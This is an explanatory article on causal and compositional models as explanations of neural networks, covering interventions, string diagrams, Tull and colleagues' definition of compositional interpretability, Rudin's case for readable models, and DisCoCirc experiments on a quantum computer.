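# Causal and compositional models as explanations of neural networks

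## Causal models, string diagrams and the inside of a neural network

Causal and compositional models describe a neural network as a diagram in which each part has a stated meaning and the connections show which parts can affect which. A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated arithmetic. A training procedure sets most of that arithmetic by adjusting it until the outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody can say offhand what the individual steps are for. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs, hope that a causal or compositional model could explain these steps. They draw on the theory of causal models, which Judea Pearl and his collaborators developed along with Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. They also draw on category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they fit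 together, which contributes a graphical notation called string diagrams.

### What the weights leave out

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a separate weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A neuron's output on a particular input is called its activation, which varies from input to input.

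Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute every activation on any input. The Stanford AI Lab, in a post on explaining neural networks, finds it something of a paradox that a trained network is a closed, deterministic system whose causal relations can all be inspected, yet working through the arithmetic does not show whether the network will cope with unusual inputs, treat groups of people fairly or be safe to deploy. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024; XAI is short for explainable AI) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. A model is a black box if outsiders cannot see its workings, for instance because a company keeps them secret. A white-box model, whose parameters are all visible, can still be opaque because its workings are too complex for anyone to understand, so publishing a model's weights does not make it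 less opaque.

The Stanford post's example is a very small network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, using a single hidden layer of three neurons. If we leave out the nonlinear function to keep the arithmetic simple, different weights can produce the right sum in different ways. With one choice of weights, the first hidden neuron computes a + b, the second passes c along, the third does nothing, and the output adds them up. On the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the first two activations are 4 and 5, and the output is 9. With another choice, the first neuron computes a − b + c and the second computes 2b, so the activations are 3 and 6, and the output is again 9. Both networks always give the right sum, but "it adds the first two numbers and then the third" describes only the first network, because the second has no neuron that computes a + b. A reader can check this by eye in a network with twelve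 weights, but large language models have billions, so researchers have to test such descriptions by experiment, for example by swapping activations between runs.

### Structural causal models

A description like "first this, then that" needs a notation that makes it exact enough to be wrong. Structural causal models provide one. Such a model is a set of variables, each computed by a fixed function from its direct causes and an outside term. Here is a chain of three variables:

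```
x = u_x
m = x + u_m
y = 2m + u_y
```

The variables x, m and y are endogenous, which means that the model explains them. The u terms are exogenous, and they stand for noise or background conditions that the model does not explain. In *Causal models in string diagrams*, Lorenz and Tull (2023) give each endogenous variable exactly one exogenous term of its own, which has no causes inside the model and has a probability distribution over its values. They call such a model a functional causal model. All the randomness comes from the u terms, so once they have values, the functions determine x, m and y. For example, if u_x = 1, u_m = 2 and u_y = 0, then x = 1, m = 3 and y = 6. The model's causal graph is x → m → y, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and it may not contain loops.

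An intervention sets a variable to a value regardless of what would normally determine it. The intervention written do(m = 5) in standard notation replaces the equation for m with m = 5 and leaves the other equations alone. In the case above, x is still 1, while y becomes 10. The arrow from x to m is gone, so further changes to x can't affect y. Lorenz and Tull also allow gentler interventions, which can replace any function with another as long as this creates no loop. An experimenter who can only nudge m towards 5 would replace its equation with a probability distribution centred on 5.

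Setting a variable differs from observing it. Suppose that x and u_m are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who sees m = 2 can conclude that x = 1, because m can't total 2 when x = 0. An experimenter who forces m to be 2 learns nothing about x, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

In the chain this affects only what one infers about causes. Where two variables share a cause, it also changes what one should predict about effects. Lorenz and Tull use the example of smoking (S), which puts tar in the lungs (T), which contributes to lung cancer (L), while a genetic condition (B) may make people both likelier to smoke and likelier to develop cancer. The probabilities of tar and cancer among people who happen to smoke, and among people whom someone has made smoke, are:

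```
seeing:   P(T, L | S = s)      =  Σ_B  P(L | T, B) · P(T | s) · P(B | s)
setting:  P(T, L ; do(S = s))  =  Σ_B  P(L | T, B) · P(T | s) · P(B)
```

The formulas differ only in the last factor. The first uses P(B | s) because smokers carry the gene more often than other people do, while the second uses P(B) because forcing someone to smoke does not change their genes. Someone who uses the first formula to predict the result of a smoking ban will attribute some of the gene's effect to smoking.

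The causal framework distinguishes three kinds of questions. Associational questions are about what to expect of one variable after observing another. Interventional questions are about what would happen to one variable if someone forced another to take a particular value. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if some variable had been different but the background conditions had been the same. An example is whether Mary would have had a headache if she had taken an aspirin.

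Each kind of question requires more of the model than the one before it. The first requires only probabilities. The second also requires the causal arrows and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The third requires the functions themselves, since, as Lorenz and Tull point out, many structural models yield the same probabilities. For example, let x be 0 or 1, and let u_m be +1 or −1 with equal chance. In model A, m is always x + u_m. In model B, m is x + u_m when x is 0 but x − u_m when x is 1. No experiment that sets x and records m could distinguish these models, because at each value of x both give the same two results with equal chance. Suppose that in one case x was 0 and m was 1, so u_m was +1. Had x been 1, m would have been 2 under model A and 0 under model B. Both answers use the value of u_m from the actual case. A twin network makes this explicit by drawing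 a factual and a counterfactual copy of the variables that share the same exogenous terms.

### Reading a string diagram

A causal graph shows the variables and the arrows between them, but the functions have no place in the picture; they sit in a separate list of equations. String diagrams bring the two together. A wire is a variable, and a box is a process that turns the variables on its lower wires into those on its upper wires. One reads the drawing from bottom to top. Boxes combine in sequence, when the output wire of one plugs into the matching input of the next, and side by side, when they run in parallel without touching. A plain wire leaves its value as it is. A box with no wires coming in is a source, which supplies a value or a probability distribution. Drawn this way, the chain looks like this:

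```
               y
               |
       [   2m + u_y   ]
        |            |
        m           u_y
        |            |
  [  x + u_m  ]   (noise)
   |         |
   x        u_m
   |         |
(source)  (noise)
```

The last two symbols in the notation are the copy, which splits a wire into two that carry the same value, and the discard, which ends a wire whose value nobody uses. With these, any loop-free causal graph can be turned into a string diagram by a fixed recipe, which Lorenz and Tull credit to Fong. Each variable gets one box, with its direct causes as inputs and the variable itself as output. One copy of the output wire goes to each effect that needs it, and another goes to the top of the diagram if the variable is to be read off there. In the drawing above, only y comes out at the top. To read off m as well, one would copy its wire and run the extra branch to the top.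 The recipe also works in reverse, so a graph and its diagram hold the same information about which variable depends on which.

String diagrams obey rules that let us calculate by redrawing them. Under one rule, discarding all of a box's outputs is equivalent to discarding all of its inputs. To apply the earlier intervention do(m = 5), we cut the wire m, put a discard on the lower end and attach a source that supplies 5 to the upper end. The box x + u_m now feeds only a discard, so the rule erases it and moves the discards down onto the wires x and u_m. The sources of those wires then feed only discards, so they disappear too. This leaves the box for y with inputs 5 and u_y, so y = 10 + u_y. The calculation also proves that x has no effect on y after the intervention.

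### Structure and implementation

That proof doesn't depend on the lower box adding, so it would also hold if the box multiplied or used a table of probabilities. The diagram specifies how the boxes are connected, but we still have to choose what each wire carries and what each box does. Tull and colleagues call the connections the model's structure and these choices its implementation, or semantics. The box between x and m could contain an addition, a table giving the probability of each m for each x, or a small neural network, with vectors on the wires instead of single numbers. On a quantum computer, it could be a step in a circuit.

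The implementation must preserve the way the diagram joins its boxes. Once someone has chosen the contents of two boxes, the joined boxes must do whatever those contents do when run one after the other or side by side, depending on how the diagram places them. Choosing contents for each separate part therefore fixes the behaviour of every diagram built from those parts. Mathematicians call an assignment that preserves composition in this way a functor. Tull and colleagues define a compositional model as a structure together with a functor that implements it, and structural causal models are one special case.

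Neither the causal nor the compositional structure of a model gives its parts a meaning. One can correctly draw an ordinary neural network as a string diagram with a wire for every neuron, but most of the wires will not stand for anything people have a word for, so the links to human concepts have to come from somewhere else.

### The network's causes and the world's

The diagram of an ordinary network is also a causal model. Each activation is a variable, its direct causes are the activations that feed into it, and its function is the weighted sum followed by the nonlinear step. The usual network has no noise terms, and its inputs have no equations because they come from outside. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) contrasts the computational model inside an AI system, which is "perfectly known", with a scientist's detailed model of the weather or the brain, which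 at best approximates a truth that nobody has access to. An experimenter can overwrite any activation in the network, rerun the later layers and see exactly what changes. This complete knowledge is less useful than it sounds, because the arrows rule out almost nothing. Tull and colleagues observe that in a typical trained network nearly everything in one layer has some influence on everything in the next.

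This computation has one causal structure, and whatever the inputs describe, such as people and their debts or patients and their illnesses, has another. Both consist of variables and arrows, and the same words (cause, effect, intervention) apply to both, so it is easy to mistake a fact about one for a fact about the other. Tull and colleagues show how this happens with a loan example adapted from Freiesleben. A bank decides on loans using a model whose inputs are age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets. It rejects an applicant and explains that they would have got the loan if their salary had been £5,000 higher and they had owned two pets.

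To see what the explanation is worth, put some invented numbers behind it. Say the model's score is the salary in thousands of pounds plus three points for each pet, with the other inputs playing no part, and the bank lends at 41 or above. An applicant with £30,000 and no pets scores 30. With £35,000 and two pets the score would be 41, so the bank has told the truth about its model. (It could as truthfully have said "with four pets", since explanations of this kind are seldom unique.)

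Training may have led the model to add points for pets because, in the bank's past records, people who owned their homes kept more animals and also repaid more reliably. Home ownership is not among the inputs, so the number of pets stands in for it. The arrow from pets to the decision is real inside the model, where two pets always add six points. But in the world, owning a home is a common cause of keeping pets and of repaying, much as the gene was a common cause of smoking and cancer. An applicant who gets two dogs to obtain the loan intervenes on the number of pets, which raises the score without changing the chance of repayment.

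The advice about salary has a different flaw. The explanation changes one or two inputs and keeps the rest fixed, but a better-paid job may also mean a move, a new loan and less capital in the bank. An applicant who comes back a year later may then match the explanation only in salary. XAI researchers call such explanations counterfactual explanations. Tull and colleagues argue that they are not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, because the bank's model doesn't represent how its inputs affect one another.

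The example is easy to misread because the bank's model is part of the world. The model determines who gets the money, so the explanation is causal and correct as a statement about getting a loan, but it is a mistake to read it as a statement about being able to repay it.

A more accurate model would not remove the problem. Tull and colleagues imagine one that predicts strokes from age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index, and that matches the true probabilities perfectly. For a patient with a 15% risk, a standard explanation method gives each of the four inputs a weight that approximates how the prediction depends on that input near the patient's values. These weights would be a poor guide to lowering the risk, because changing one factor may well alter the others, and the model was not trained to predict the effects of such a change. Tull and colleagues quote Freiesleben's view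 that an explanation of the model carries over to the process it models only if the model, and the way its inputs encode the world, preserve the essential structure of that process.

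## How a diagram of a model could explain its behaviour

In the loan and stroke examples, someone varied the inputs and summarised how the output changed, without looking inside the model. Tull and colleagues, who wrote their paper at the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, want explanations that refer to a model's inner parts. This is only possible if those parts mean something to people, so Tull and colleagues start from an older argument about which models people should use for serious decisions.

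### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made that argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Developers often train an opaque model and then use a separate method to explain its outputs. Rudin thinks this is likely to do harm in criminal justice, healthcare and similar fields, and that developers should build models people can follow unaided. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction between high and low stakes. Machine learning developed through tasks like recognising handwriting and placing online adverts, where a wrong answer does little harm, but in a high-stakes decision even one false positive may be too many. During the Californian wildfires of 2018, for example, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside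 company's proprietary model, whose calculations the public could not check.

Tull and colleagues set out several of Rudin's reasons. One is that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful. If it matched everything the original model computes, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the opaque version. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, a defendant who is denied bail can't tell whether their case is among the other 10%. Rudin also objects to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's answer but don't show what the network did with them. The map for "Siberian husky" could be essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

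The point about faithfulness works best against explanations that imitate the model, such as a simple formula fitted to its outputs near one case. A short statement can still be exactly true of a complicated model. For example, "The number of pets has no effect on the decision" could be perfectly accurate without copying the bank's model, and Tull and colleagues hope to read such statements off a diagram.

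Many developers put up with opacity because they think it buys accuracy. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tables of data whose columns already mean something. One of her examples concerns COMPAS, a proprietary system for predicting whether people released from prison will reoffend. She claims that the following list of rules performs equally well:

```
if       age is 18–20 and sex is male           → predict arrest within two years
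else if  age is 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences    → predict arrest
else if  more than three prior offences         → predict arrest
else                                            → predict no arrest
```

When a court uses a list of rules that people can read, a defendant can check that the court has their correct age and number of offences, and a lawyer can object to the use of sex. They couldn't do either if the formula were secret. The list may still be unfair, but people can see which rules they are disputing.

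Photographs and free text aren't organised into columns that each have a meaning, and Tull and colleagues accept that opaque networks may be more accurate on a wider range of tasks. But they agree with Rudin that a team can often find an equally accurate readable model for a particular problem if it is willing to put in the time and bring in the expertise.

### Naming wires, boxes and values

Researchers who write about readable models usually list examples, such as short decision trees and simple formulas, without defining what these have in common. Tull and colleagues propose a definition based on the compositional models of the previous section. The diagrams of these models may come with equations that certain combinations of boxes must satisfy. Tull and colleagues add to such a model an interpretation, which assigns human concepts to some or all of the model.

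An abstract interpretation says what each wire or box stands for. A concrete interpretation says what the particular values on a wire mean. Their example is a model that predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be:

```
          slipperiness
               |
      [ makes slippery ]
               |
            wetness
               |
      [ total moisture ]
         |           |
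     sprinkler      rain
         |           |
  [activation]  [average rainfall]
         |           |
         +---copy----+
               |
            season
```

The names in the drawing are the abstract interpretation. They would stay the same if someone replaced the formula in the "total moisture" box with a neural network. The concrete interpretation also gives meanings to the values on the wires, so 1 on the sprinkler wire means "on", 0 means "off", and a positive number on the rain wire is an amount in millimetres. The two interpretations have to agree, so a wire named "rain" can't carry values that mean temperatures. A value's meaning also depends on which wire it is on, so 0.5 could be a medium brightness on one wire and a size on another.

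An interpretation may not cover everything in a model. Tull and colleagues call it complete when every wire and box has a name, and they define a stronger notion that also requires every possible value to have a meaning. Even the slippery-ground model doesn't meet the stronger requirement, because its slipperiness wire can carry any number, but only numbers between 0 and 1 represent a degree of slipperiness.

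They leave it to the researcher or user to decide what makes a concept human-friendly. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), which also uses string diagrams, defines a model as interpretable only with respect to a particular reference user. Under this definition, a diagram whose labels make sense to a cardiologist may not be interpretable for the patient.

### Which models pass the test

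Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable if it has a complete interpretation. They count names for the wires and boxes as enough, but think a model is better still if its values also have meanings and its structure matches the part of the world it describes.

A string diagram can explain a decision tree's behaviour, because anyone can understand each box. The diagram also looks much like the tree a statistician would draw. One such tree predicts bike rentals from the temperature and the number of days since 2011. The lowest box checks whether at most 400 days have passed. If they have, the next box checks whether at most 100 days have passed. Otherwise, the next box checks whether the temperature is at least 11 degrees. In the string diagram, each of these boxes sends the data up both of its branches, together with a flag that stays true only on the branch matching the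 result. On day 450, at 15 degrees, the flag is true at just one of the tree's four ends. That end outputs its predicted number of rentals, the other three output zero, and a last box adds the four outputs.

Linear models multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, usually with a constant. The invented loan model in the previous section, which added three points for each pet, is linear. It passes the test because all its parts have a plain meaning. The weight on pets, for example, is the number of points added for each extra pet. Pets have nothing to do with repaying a loan, but the test is whether people can understand the model's parts, not whether the model is right about the world.

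A causal model is interpretable if its variables stand for things researchers can name and its boxes stand for the mechanisms that connect them. It is not interpretable if it includes a hidden common cause that nobody can identify, which researchers sometimes include because they can't rule it out. The parts of an interpretable causal model are more useful than those of a linear model. Someone with a causal model can replace one mechanism, keep the others and work out the effect of a policy, whereas a weight in a loan formula can only be used to compute the score. Tull and colleagues use the term "compositional framework" for the set of meaningful calculations that a structure allows.

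A string diagram of a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, does not by itself explain the model's behaviour, because without further research only the input words and the output prediction have a meaning. A transformer turns each word or word fragment into a vector, and components called attention heads then move information between positions in the text. In the diagram, an attention head is a group of boxes joined by wires called queries, keys and values. The head compares queries with keys to determine how much of each value to pass on. These names describe the arithmetic, but not what a particular head contributes when the text is, for example, a loan application.

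Researchers can try to supply the missing names after training, and some have argued that certain heads respond to grammatical features. Tull and colleagues doubt that this will ever cover a whole network. They draw on Freiesleben and a co-author, who argue that a network trained only to do well at a task has no reason to use human concepts. Some training methods even discourage a network from keeping one concept in one place. Dropout, for instance, switches off random neurons during training, which encourages the network to spread information around.

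A diagram can pass this test and still explain little. Suppose a bank draws its entire neural network as one box, labels it "credit decision", and names the inputs and the output. The interpretation is complete because every wire and box has a name, but the diagram doesn't show how the bank decides. Tull and colleagues recognise this problem, and the models they have in mind have a "rich" structure of many meaningful parts. They tie richness to the calculations that the structure allows, but leave a formal definition for later. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in any diagram whose boxes contain neural networks, because the diagram can explain how the boxes work together but not what happens inside each one.

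### What missing connections rule out

The simplest kind of explanation relies on missing connections. If no upward path in a diagram leads from an input to an output, changing the input can't affect the output. Tull and colleagues call this a no-influence argument. The proof uses the rule from the previous section that a box disappears if all its outputs are discarded.

One example is DisCoCirc, a type of language model that turns a text into a diagram with a wire for each person or thing and a box for each word that acts on them. For the text "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", a box "hired" joins the wires of Alice and Bob, and a box "spoke to" higher up joins those of Alice and Claire. To find out about Bob at the end, we discard the final states of Alice and Claire. These are the only outputs of the "spoke to" box, so the box disappears from the diagram along with Claire's wire.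 Claire therefore has no influence on Bob in this model, whatever neural networks are in the boxes, provided they obey the discard rule: discarding all of a box's outputs is the same as discarding its inputs.

The conclusion depends on the order of events. If Alice speaks to Claire first and hires Bob afterwards, a path runs from Claire through Alice to Bob, and the argument fails. This dependence on order makes sense for a story, where Claire may have recommended Bob, but Tull and colleagues note that it may be unwelcome in texts where sentence order doesn't matter. In a longer story in which everyone eventually meets everyone else, few paths will be missing and the method will be of little use.

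Ordinary networks have this problem from the start because their layers are densely connected. Tull and colleagues concede that no-influence statements about a trained deep network will hold approximately at best. Many explanation methods therefore measure how strongly each input affects the output. Tull and colleagues see exact no-influence arguments as a reason to build models with sparser wiring, but that doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing dense model.

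### Changing a part inside the diagram

Where a connection does exist, one can find out what it does by altering the diagram. Tull and colleagues call this diagram surgery, a term from earlier work on causal models. It includes causal interventions and the usual practice of changing a model's inputs, but it can also change any box between the inputs and outputs.

The slippery-ground model, with some invented numbers, shows why that matters. In summer, 1 mm of rain falls and the sprinkler adds 4 mm. In autumn, 6 mm of rain falls and the sprinkler is off. The ground is slippery whenever it has more than 3 mm of water on it, so it is slippery in both seasons. Someone who can only change the input from summer to autumn sees no difference in the output and may conclude that the season is irrelevant. If we keep the season at summer but replace the "activation" box with one that always outputs "off",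 wetness falls from 5 mm to 1 mm and the ground is no longer slippery. So the ground was slippery because of the sprinkler in summer and because of the rain in autumn.

Tull and colleagues give an example using the story about Alice. Suppose the model answers yes to the question "Is Bob employed?" To check that the answer depends on the right part of the text, we can replace the box "hired" with "fired", or remove it, and see whether the answer changes. We could do something similar with an ordinary chatbot by typing in a different story. With the diagram, however, we already know from the no-influence argument that Claire doesn't affect the answer, so we only need to examine the small part that leads to Bob, and what we find there will hold whatever the text says about Claire.

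Surgery can also add a box that reads a value from the model without changing the model's behaviour. On a classical computer, copying a wire doesn't disturb it, so a researcher can feed the copy into a separate classifier with named outputs. For example, a network might read a film review word by word and update its state, a list of numbers, after each word. People can't interpret these numbers, but a classifier for positive and negative sentiment could show how the state changes when the network reaches "not" and again when it reaches "good".

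A researcher can perform surgery on any diagram, including that of a transformer. Tull and colleagues count this as an explanation only if both the part removed and the part that replaces it have an interpretation. If setting neuron 812 to zero changes the answer, that doesn't explain the answer until someone knows what neuron 812 represents. As with the loan model, surgery reveals a fact about the model, which may be wrong about the garden.

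### Deriving the answer from equations

Tull and colleagues' third kind of explanation, the rewrite explanation, is a proof that the model must give the answer it gives. One starts with the diagram of the model and its input, and replaces pieces of it with equal pieces until only the answer is left. Every diagram along the way must consist of interpreted parts. Otherwise, following a neural network's arithmetic neuron by neuron for hundreds of diagrams would count as an explanation.

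In a rule-based model, this just means following the rules. For example, the list of rules for predicting arrest can be applied to a 22-year-old with three prior offences. The first rule doesn't apply, since it requires an age of 18 to 20. The second does, so the output is "arrest". The derivation doesn't use the person's sex, so it holds for both men and women.

The method becomes more interesting when the boxes are learned and someone knows equations between them. Tull and colleagues use a short story that puts Bob in the kitchen and Claire in the garden and has Alice follow Bob, and then they ask the model where Alice is. The diagram has a wire for each person and place, and the question is a box on Alice's wire, with discards on all the others. Suppose that the boxes obey two rules. If one person follows another, asking where the follower is gives the same result as asking where the other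 person is. If something is in a place, asking where the thing is gives the same result as asking for the location of the place. Written from left to right in the order of the text, the derivation could go like this:

```
in(Bob, kitchen)   in(Claire, garden)   follows(Alice, Bob)   where?(Alice)
in(Bob, kitchen)   in(Claire, garden)   where?(Bob)             "follows" rule
in(Bob, kitchen)   where?(Bob)                                  discard rule
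where?(kitchen)                                                 "in" rule
kitchen
```

In the first step, the "follows" rule turns the question about Alice into one about Bob. Claire and the garden now lead only to discards, so their box disappears. The "in" rule then turns the question about Bob into one about the kitchen, whose location is the kitchen. The proof covers every story of this form, whereas testing the model on a thousand stories would show only that it is right about those thousand. A reader can also interpret each line of the proof.

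Developers can reward a model for obeying the rules during training, look for rules that happen to hold after training, or build the rules into the model. To build them in, Tull and colleagues suggest splitting each wire into two strands, one for location and one for everything else. The "follows" box could then copy Bob's location onto Alice's location strand, and the question box could read that strand, so the rule would hold exactly. But the designers would then have done by hand the part of the work that the explanation describes.

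The rules a network learns will usually hold only approximately. Using them in a proof requires a measure of how far apart two processes are, and small errors in the pieces of a diagram must lead to a limited error in the whole. Suppose the boxes output probabilities, the "follows" rule is accurate to within 2 percentage points on every input, the "in" rule to within 3, and all the other steps are exact. Further probabilistic processing can't increase this kind of error, so the total error is at most 5 points, and the model must answer "kitchen" with a probability of at least 95%. In a proof with 50 steps, each accurate to within 2 points, the errors could add up to 100 points, so the proof would guarantee nothing.

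In ordinary neural networks, by contrast, later boxes can magnify an error. If the next box multiplies its input by ten, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.1, which may be enough to change a yes to a no. The bound also requires each rule to hold for every input that could reach it. A rule found by experiment may be accurate on average but still fail badly on the unusual case that needs explaining.

Accurate approximations are useful only if the structure lets them combine. Suppose a model treats an employed homeowner as "reliable" and recommends a loan for someone described as reliable. If the model is a network that reads one word at a time, it should also recommend a loan for an employed homeowner, at least approximately. The state after "employed homeowner" is close to the state after "reliable", and the network's answer to the loan question depends only on the state. As Tull and colleagues point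 out, the same conclusion doesn't follow for a typical black-box language model, because its behaviour on the longer text isn't built from its behaviour on the shorter ones.

Tull and colleagues describe rewrite explanations as the most speculative of their proposals. Apart from rule-based models, where the method amounts to following the rules, they give only toy examples, with rules they assumed rather than found in a trained model. They say that someone still has to train a sufficiently rich model with such equations, or discover useful ones in an existing model, although they mention a DisCoCirc model that colleagues had trained for a quantum computer.

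### Wrong labels, large diagrams and missing structure

All three kinds of explanation rely on the labels, but the definition of an interpretation doesn't require anyone to check them. If the box labelled "average rainfall" in the slippery-ground model actually output humidity, which is high in the same seasons, the interpretation would still be complete. Every proof would still be valid too, because the steps depend on what the boxes do, not on their names. But a reader would wrongly believe that the box outputs average rainfall.

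Tull and colleagues are suspicious of labels that researchers attach after training, because a neuron may be active whenever a concept is present without playing the role in the computation that the concept plays in human reasoning. Their own methods provide some checks. If replacing "hired" with "fired" doesn't change the answer about Bob's job, or if a box labelled "follows" breaks the "follows" rule, something is wrong with the label or the model. Passing one such check is weak evidence, because many different functions would pass it. They also mention causal abstraction, in which researchers make matching interventions on a network and on a simpler causal model and compare the results.

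Another objection is that a reader can understand every part of a large diagram and still not understand the whole. Tull and colleagues treat size as a matter of simplicity, which they separate from interpretability, whereas most researchers count a decision tree or a linear model as readable only if it is small. On their view, a huge tree can still be interpretable, though a person might need software to trace its decisions. They borrow Lipton's distinction between a model that a person can hold in mind all at once and a model whose every part has an intuitive explanation, and they are mainly concerned with the second kind.

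Their reply works for explaining single decisions. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have over a million ends, but each applicant passes through only 20 questions, which a person can read. The reply works less well for checking whether the tree treats two groups of applicants fairly, because that depends on all the ends together. Software could check this, but it could also check a black box by running it on many applicants. A judge can take in all of Rudin's four-line list, which is part of its appeal. A model can lose that advantage and still be interpretable by Tull and colleagues' definition.

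The largest gap is that nobody has a general method for obtaining such models. Quantinuum, in its own account of the research, says that bringing them into everyday technology would require "completely redesigning how machines learn". Tull and colleagues leave open how a model could learn meaningful variables and connections from raw data such as images. They think it is perhaps naive to expect this without any human concepts in the training, and hope to keep that help to a minimum. For high-stakes decisions they agree with Rudin and recommend putting in the effort to build a model for the specific case, using experts' knowledge and algorithms that look for causal relations in data. Language is easier in one respect, because a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, can supply the diagram, so training only has to fill in the boxes.

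## Models trained with a readable structure from the start

Quantinuum's DisCoCirc fixes a text's whole diagram before training. Two other approaches fix less in advance. In interchange intervention training, researchers choose a causal graph and train an ordinary network to compute in the same way. In weight-sparse training, they limit only the number of connections, then examine how the trained network uses them.

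### How DisCoCirc answers a question

DisCoCirc represents a text as a circuit, a diagram of people, things and the words that act on them. Each word has the same trained box wherever it appears, so a model that has learned "follows" from short stories can use it in a story of any length. *A Pipeline For Discourse Circuits From CCG* (2023) describes how to turn English text into these circuits, and *Efficient Generation of Parameterised Quantum Circuits from Large Texts* (2025) deals with longer texts.

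To answer a yes-or-no question, the model turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "Bob goes in the same direction as Alice" and "Bob does not go in the same direction as Alice". Each statement has its own small circuit. The model discards every wire except Bob's and Alice's, measures how closely each statement's circuit matches the final states of those two wires, and chooses the statement with the better match.

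In *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) trained a version for a quantum computer. Each wire is a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. One can picture its state as a point on or inside a sphere. Some boxes rotate this point, while others act on two qubits and can make the state of one depend on the state of the other.

### Training on short stories and testing on long ones

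In their stories, people walk in various directions. For example, Bob walks north, Alice walks south, Bob turns around and Alice follows Bob. The question is always whether two of the people are now going the same way. In the easier set, people walk only north or south. In the harder set, they can also walk east or west and make quarter turns. The team trained one model on about 400 of the easier stories and another on 874 of the harder ones, all with at most 8 people, and then tested them on stories with up to 30 people.

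The two-direction model answered every question correctly in simulation, including questions about stories with 9 to 20 people. The computation needed to simulate the qubits on an ordinary computer grows exponentially with the number of people, so the team ran the largest stories on H1-1, a Quantinuum processor with 20 qubits, and found no significant drop in accuracy. The four-direction model's accuracy stayed above 80% for stories with up to 20 people. Its results for 21 to 30 people are hard to interpret because the team tested few stories of each size, and for some sizes the accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing.

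The team had used the stories with 9 to 20 people to choose between models, so these stories weren't a fully independent test. In a separate check, they trained five two-direction models on different splits of the data and selected them by accuracy on short stories alone. All five were perfect on the short stories, but one did worse on the longer ones. The structure therefore made good accuracy on longer stories likely but did not guarantee it.

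For comparison, Duneau and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, and also tested GPT-4. All three did about as well as guessing on the longer stories. Duneau and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fair. The DisCoCirc model treated every name as "person", and the team had built several definitions into it, so that "goes in the opposite direction of" meant following someone and then turning around. The transformer had to learn 30 names from a few hundred stories, and got only about 66% right even on the stories it had trained on. GPT-4 did no better than guessing on short stories either, so its failure was not due to length. The team tested it in April 2024, with 50 stories at a time, and the result is weak evidence about current models.

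### What the trained boxes turned out to do

The model has so few boxes that the team could examine each one. In the two-direction model, north and south are at nearly opposite poles of the sphere, and "turns around" rotates the point by almost half a turn. Thirty turns should leave a person facing the original way, but in the model they have about the same effect as one, so each turn is off by about 6 degrees. The "follows" box moves the first person's qubit to the pole that matches the second person's direction, largely regardless of where the first person was heading. This also removes the accumulated error, provided nobody has turned around more than about 15 times in a row. After that, the error exceeds 90 degrees and the point is closer to the wrong pole.

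The four-direction model had a less visible fault. It had only one qubit for each person, but recording four directions takes two bits. Training had placed north close to west and south close to east, so the model mostly distinguished two directions. It could still score over 80% because few of the stories ended with the two people at right angles to each other. Duneau and colleagues confirmed this by adding a sentence to the end of each story. Accuracy fell when the new sentence described a left or right turn, and rose to 100% when it had one person follow the other.

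The test scores alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had learned four directions. Its readable structure showed that it had not, and also showed which equations between boxes held. If Bob turns left and Alice then follows him, the result should be the same as if Alice follows Bob and then both turn left. The four-direction model breaks this rule, so a rewrite explanation that relied on the rule would be wrong.

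However, the team already knew what a correct model would look like, because the task is easy enough to solve by hand. They number the four directions from 0 to 3. A left turn adds 1 (going back to 0 after 3), and "follows" copies a number from one person to the other. Recognising a known solution in a few small boxes is much easier than working out an unknown one in thousands of large boxes.

### Neural networks in the boxes

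*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) compares quantum versions of DisCoCirc with versions whose wires carry lists of 2 to 50 numbers instead of qubits and whose boxes are small neural networks. The stories come from an extended version of bAbI, a collection of simple reading tests. In them, people walk from room to room, sometimes picking things up or dropping them, and the model has to say whether a given person is in a given place.

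Duneau tested the models on longer stories, on synonyms and on new combinations of familiar words. She gave each model a score that penalises any drop in accuracy between the training stories and the test stories:

```
score = (1 − 2 × drop in accuracy) × training accuracy
```

A model that gets 95% of the training questions and 75% of the test questions right scores 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. One that guesses throughout scores 0.5, because its accuracy doesn't drop.

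The quantum and neural versions did about equally well on longer stories and on synonyms, with 90–97% accuracy in training and 70–80% in testing. The scores were about 0.52 for longer stories and 0.65 for synonyms. On new combinations of words, both quantum models scored above 0.6, while the neural ones reached at most 0.5, and the more flexible neural model did no better than guessing. The quantum models' training settings also needed less adjusting. Duneau considers the comparison preliminary, and all the models were small.

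The longer stories were a harder test of the structure than the walking stories, because accuracy fell with length. To find out why, Duneau compared fragments of one trained quantum model's diagrams, for example with and without another person entering the room. She found that the model was poor at distinguishing who had entered a room, and when. When asked whether Andrew was in the park, it answered something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" This often gives the right answer in short stories, but in longer ones more people have been to the park, so the model answers yes too often.

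By Tull and colleagues' definition, this model has a complete interpretation, because the grammar names every wire and box before training starts. But the boxes together did not do what their names suggest. Although choosing the structure in advance allowed Duneau to discover this, it didn't ensure that training would give the parts their intended meanings.

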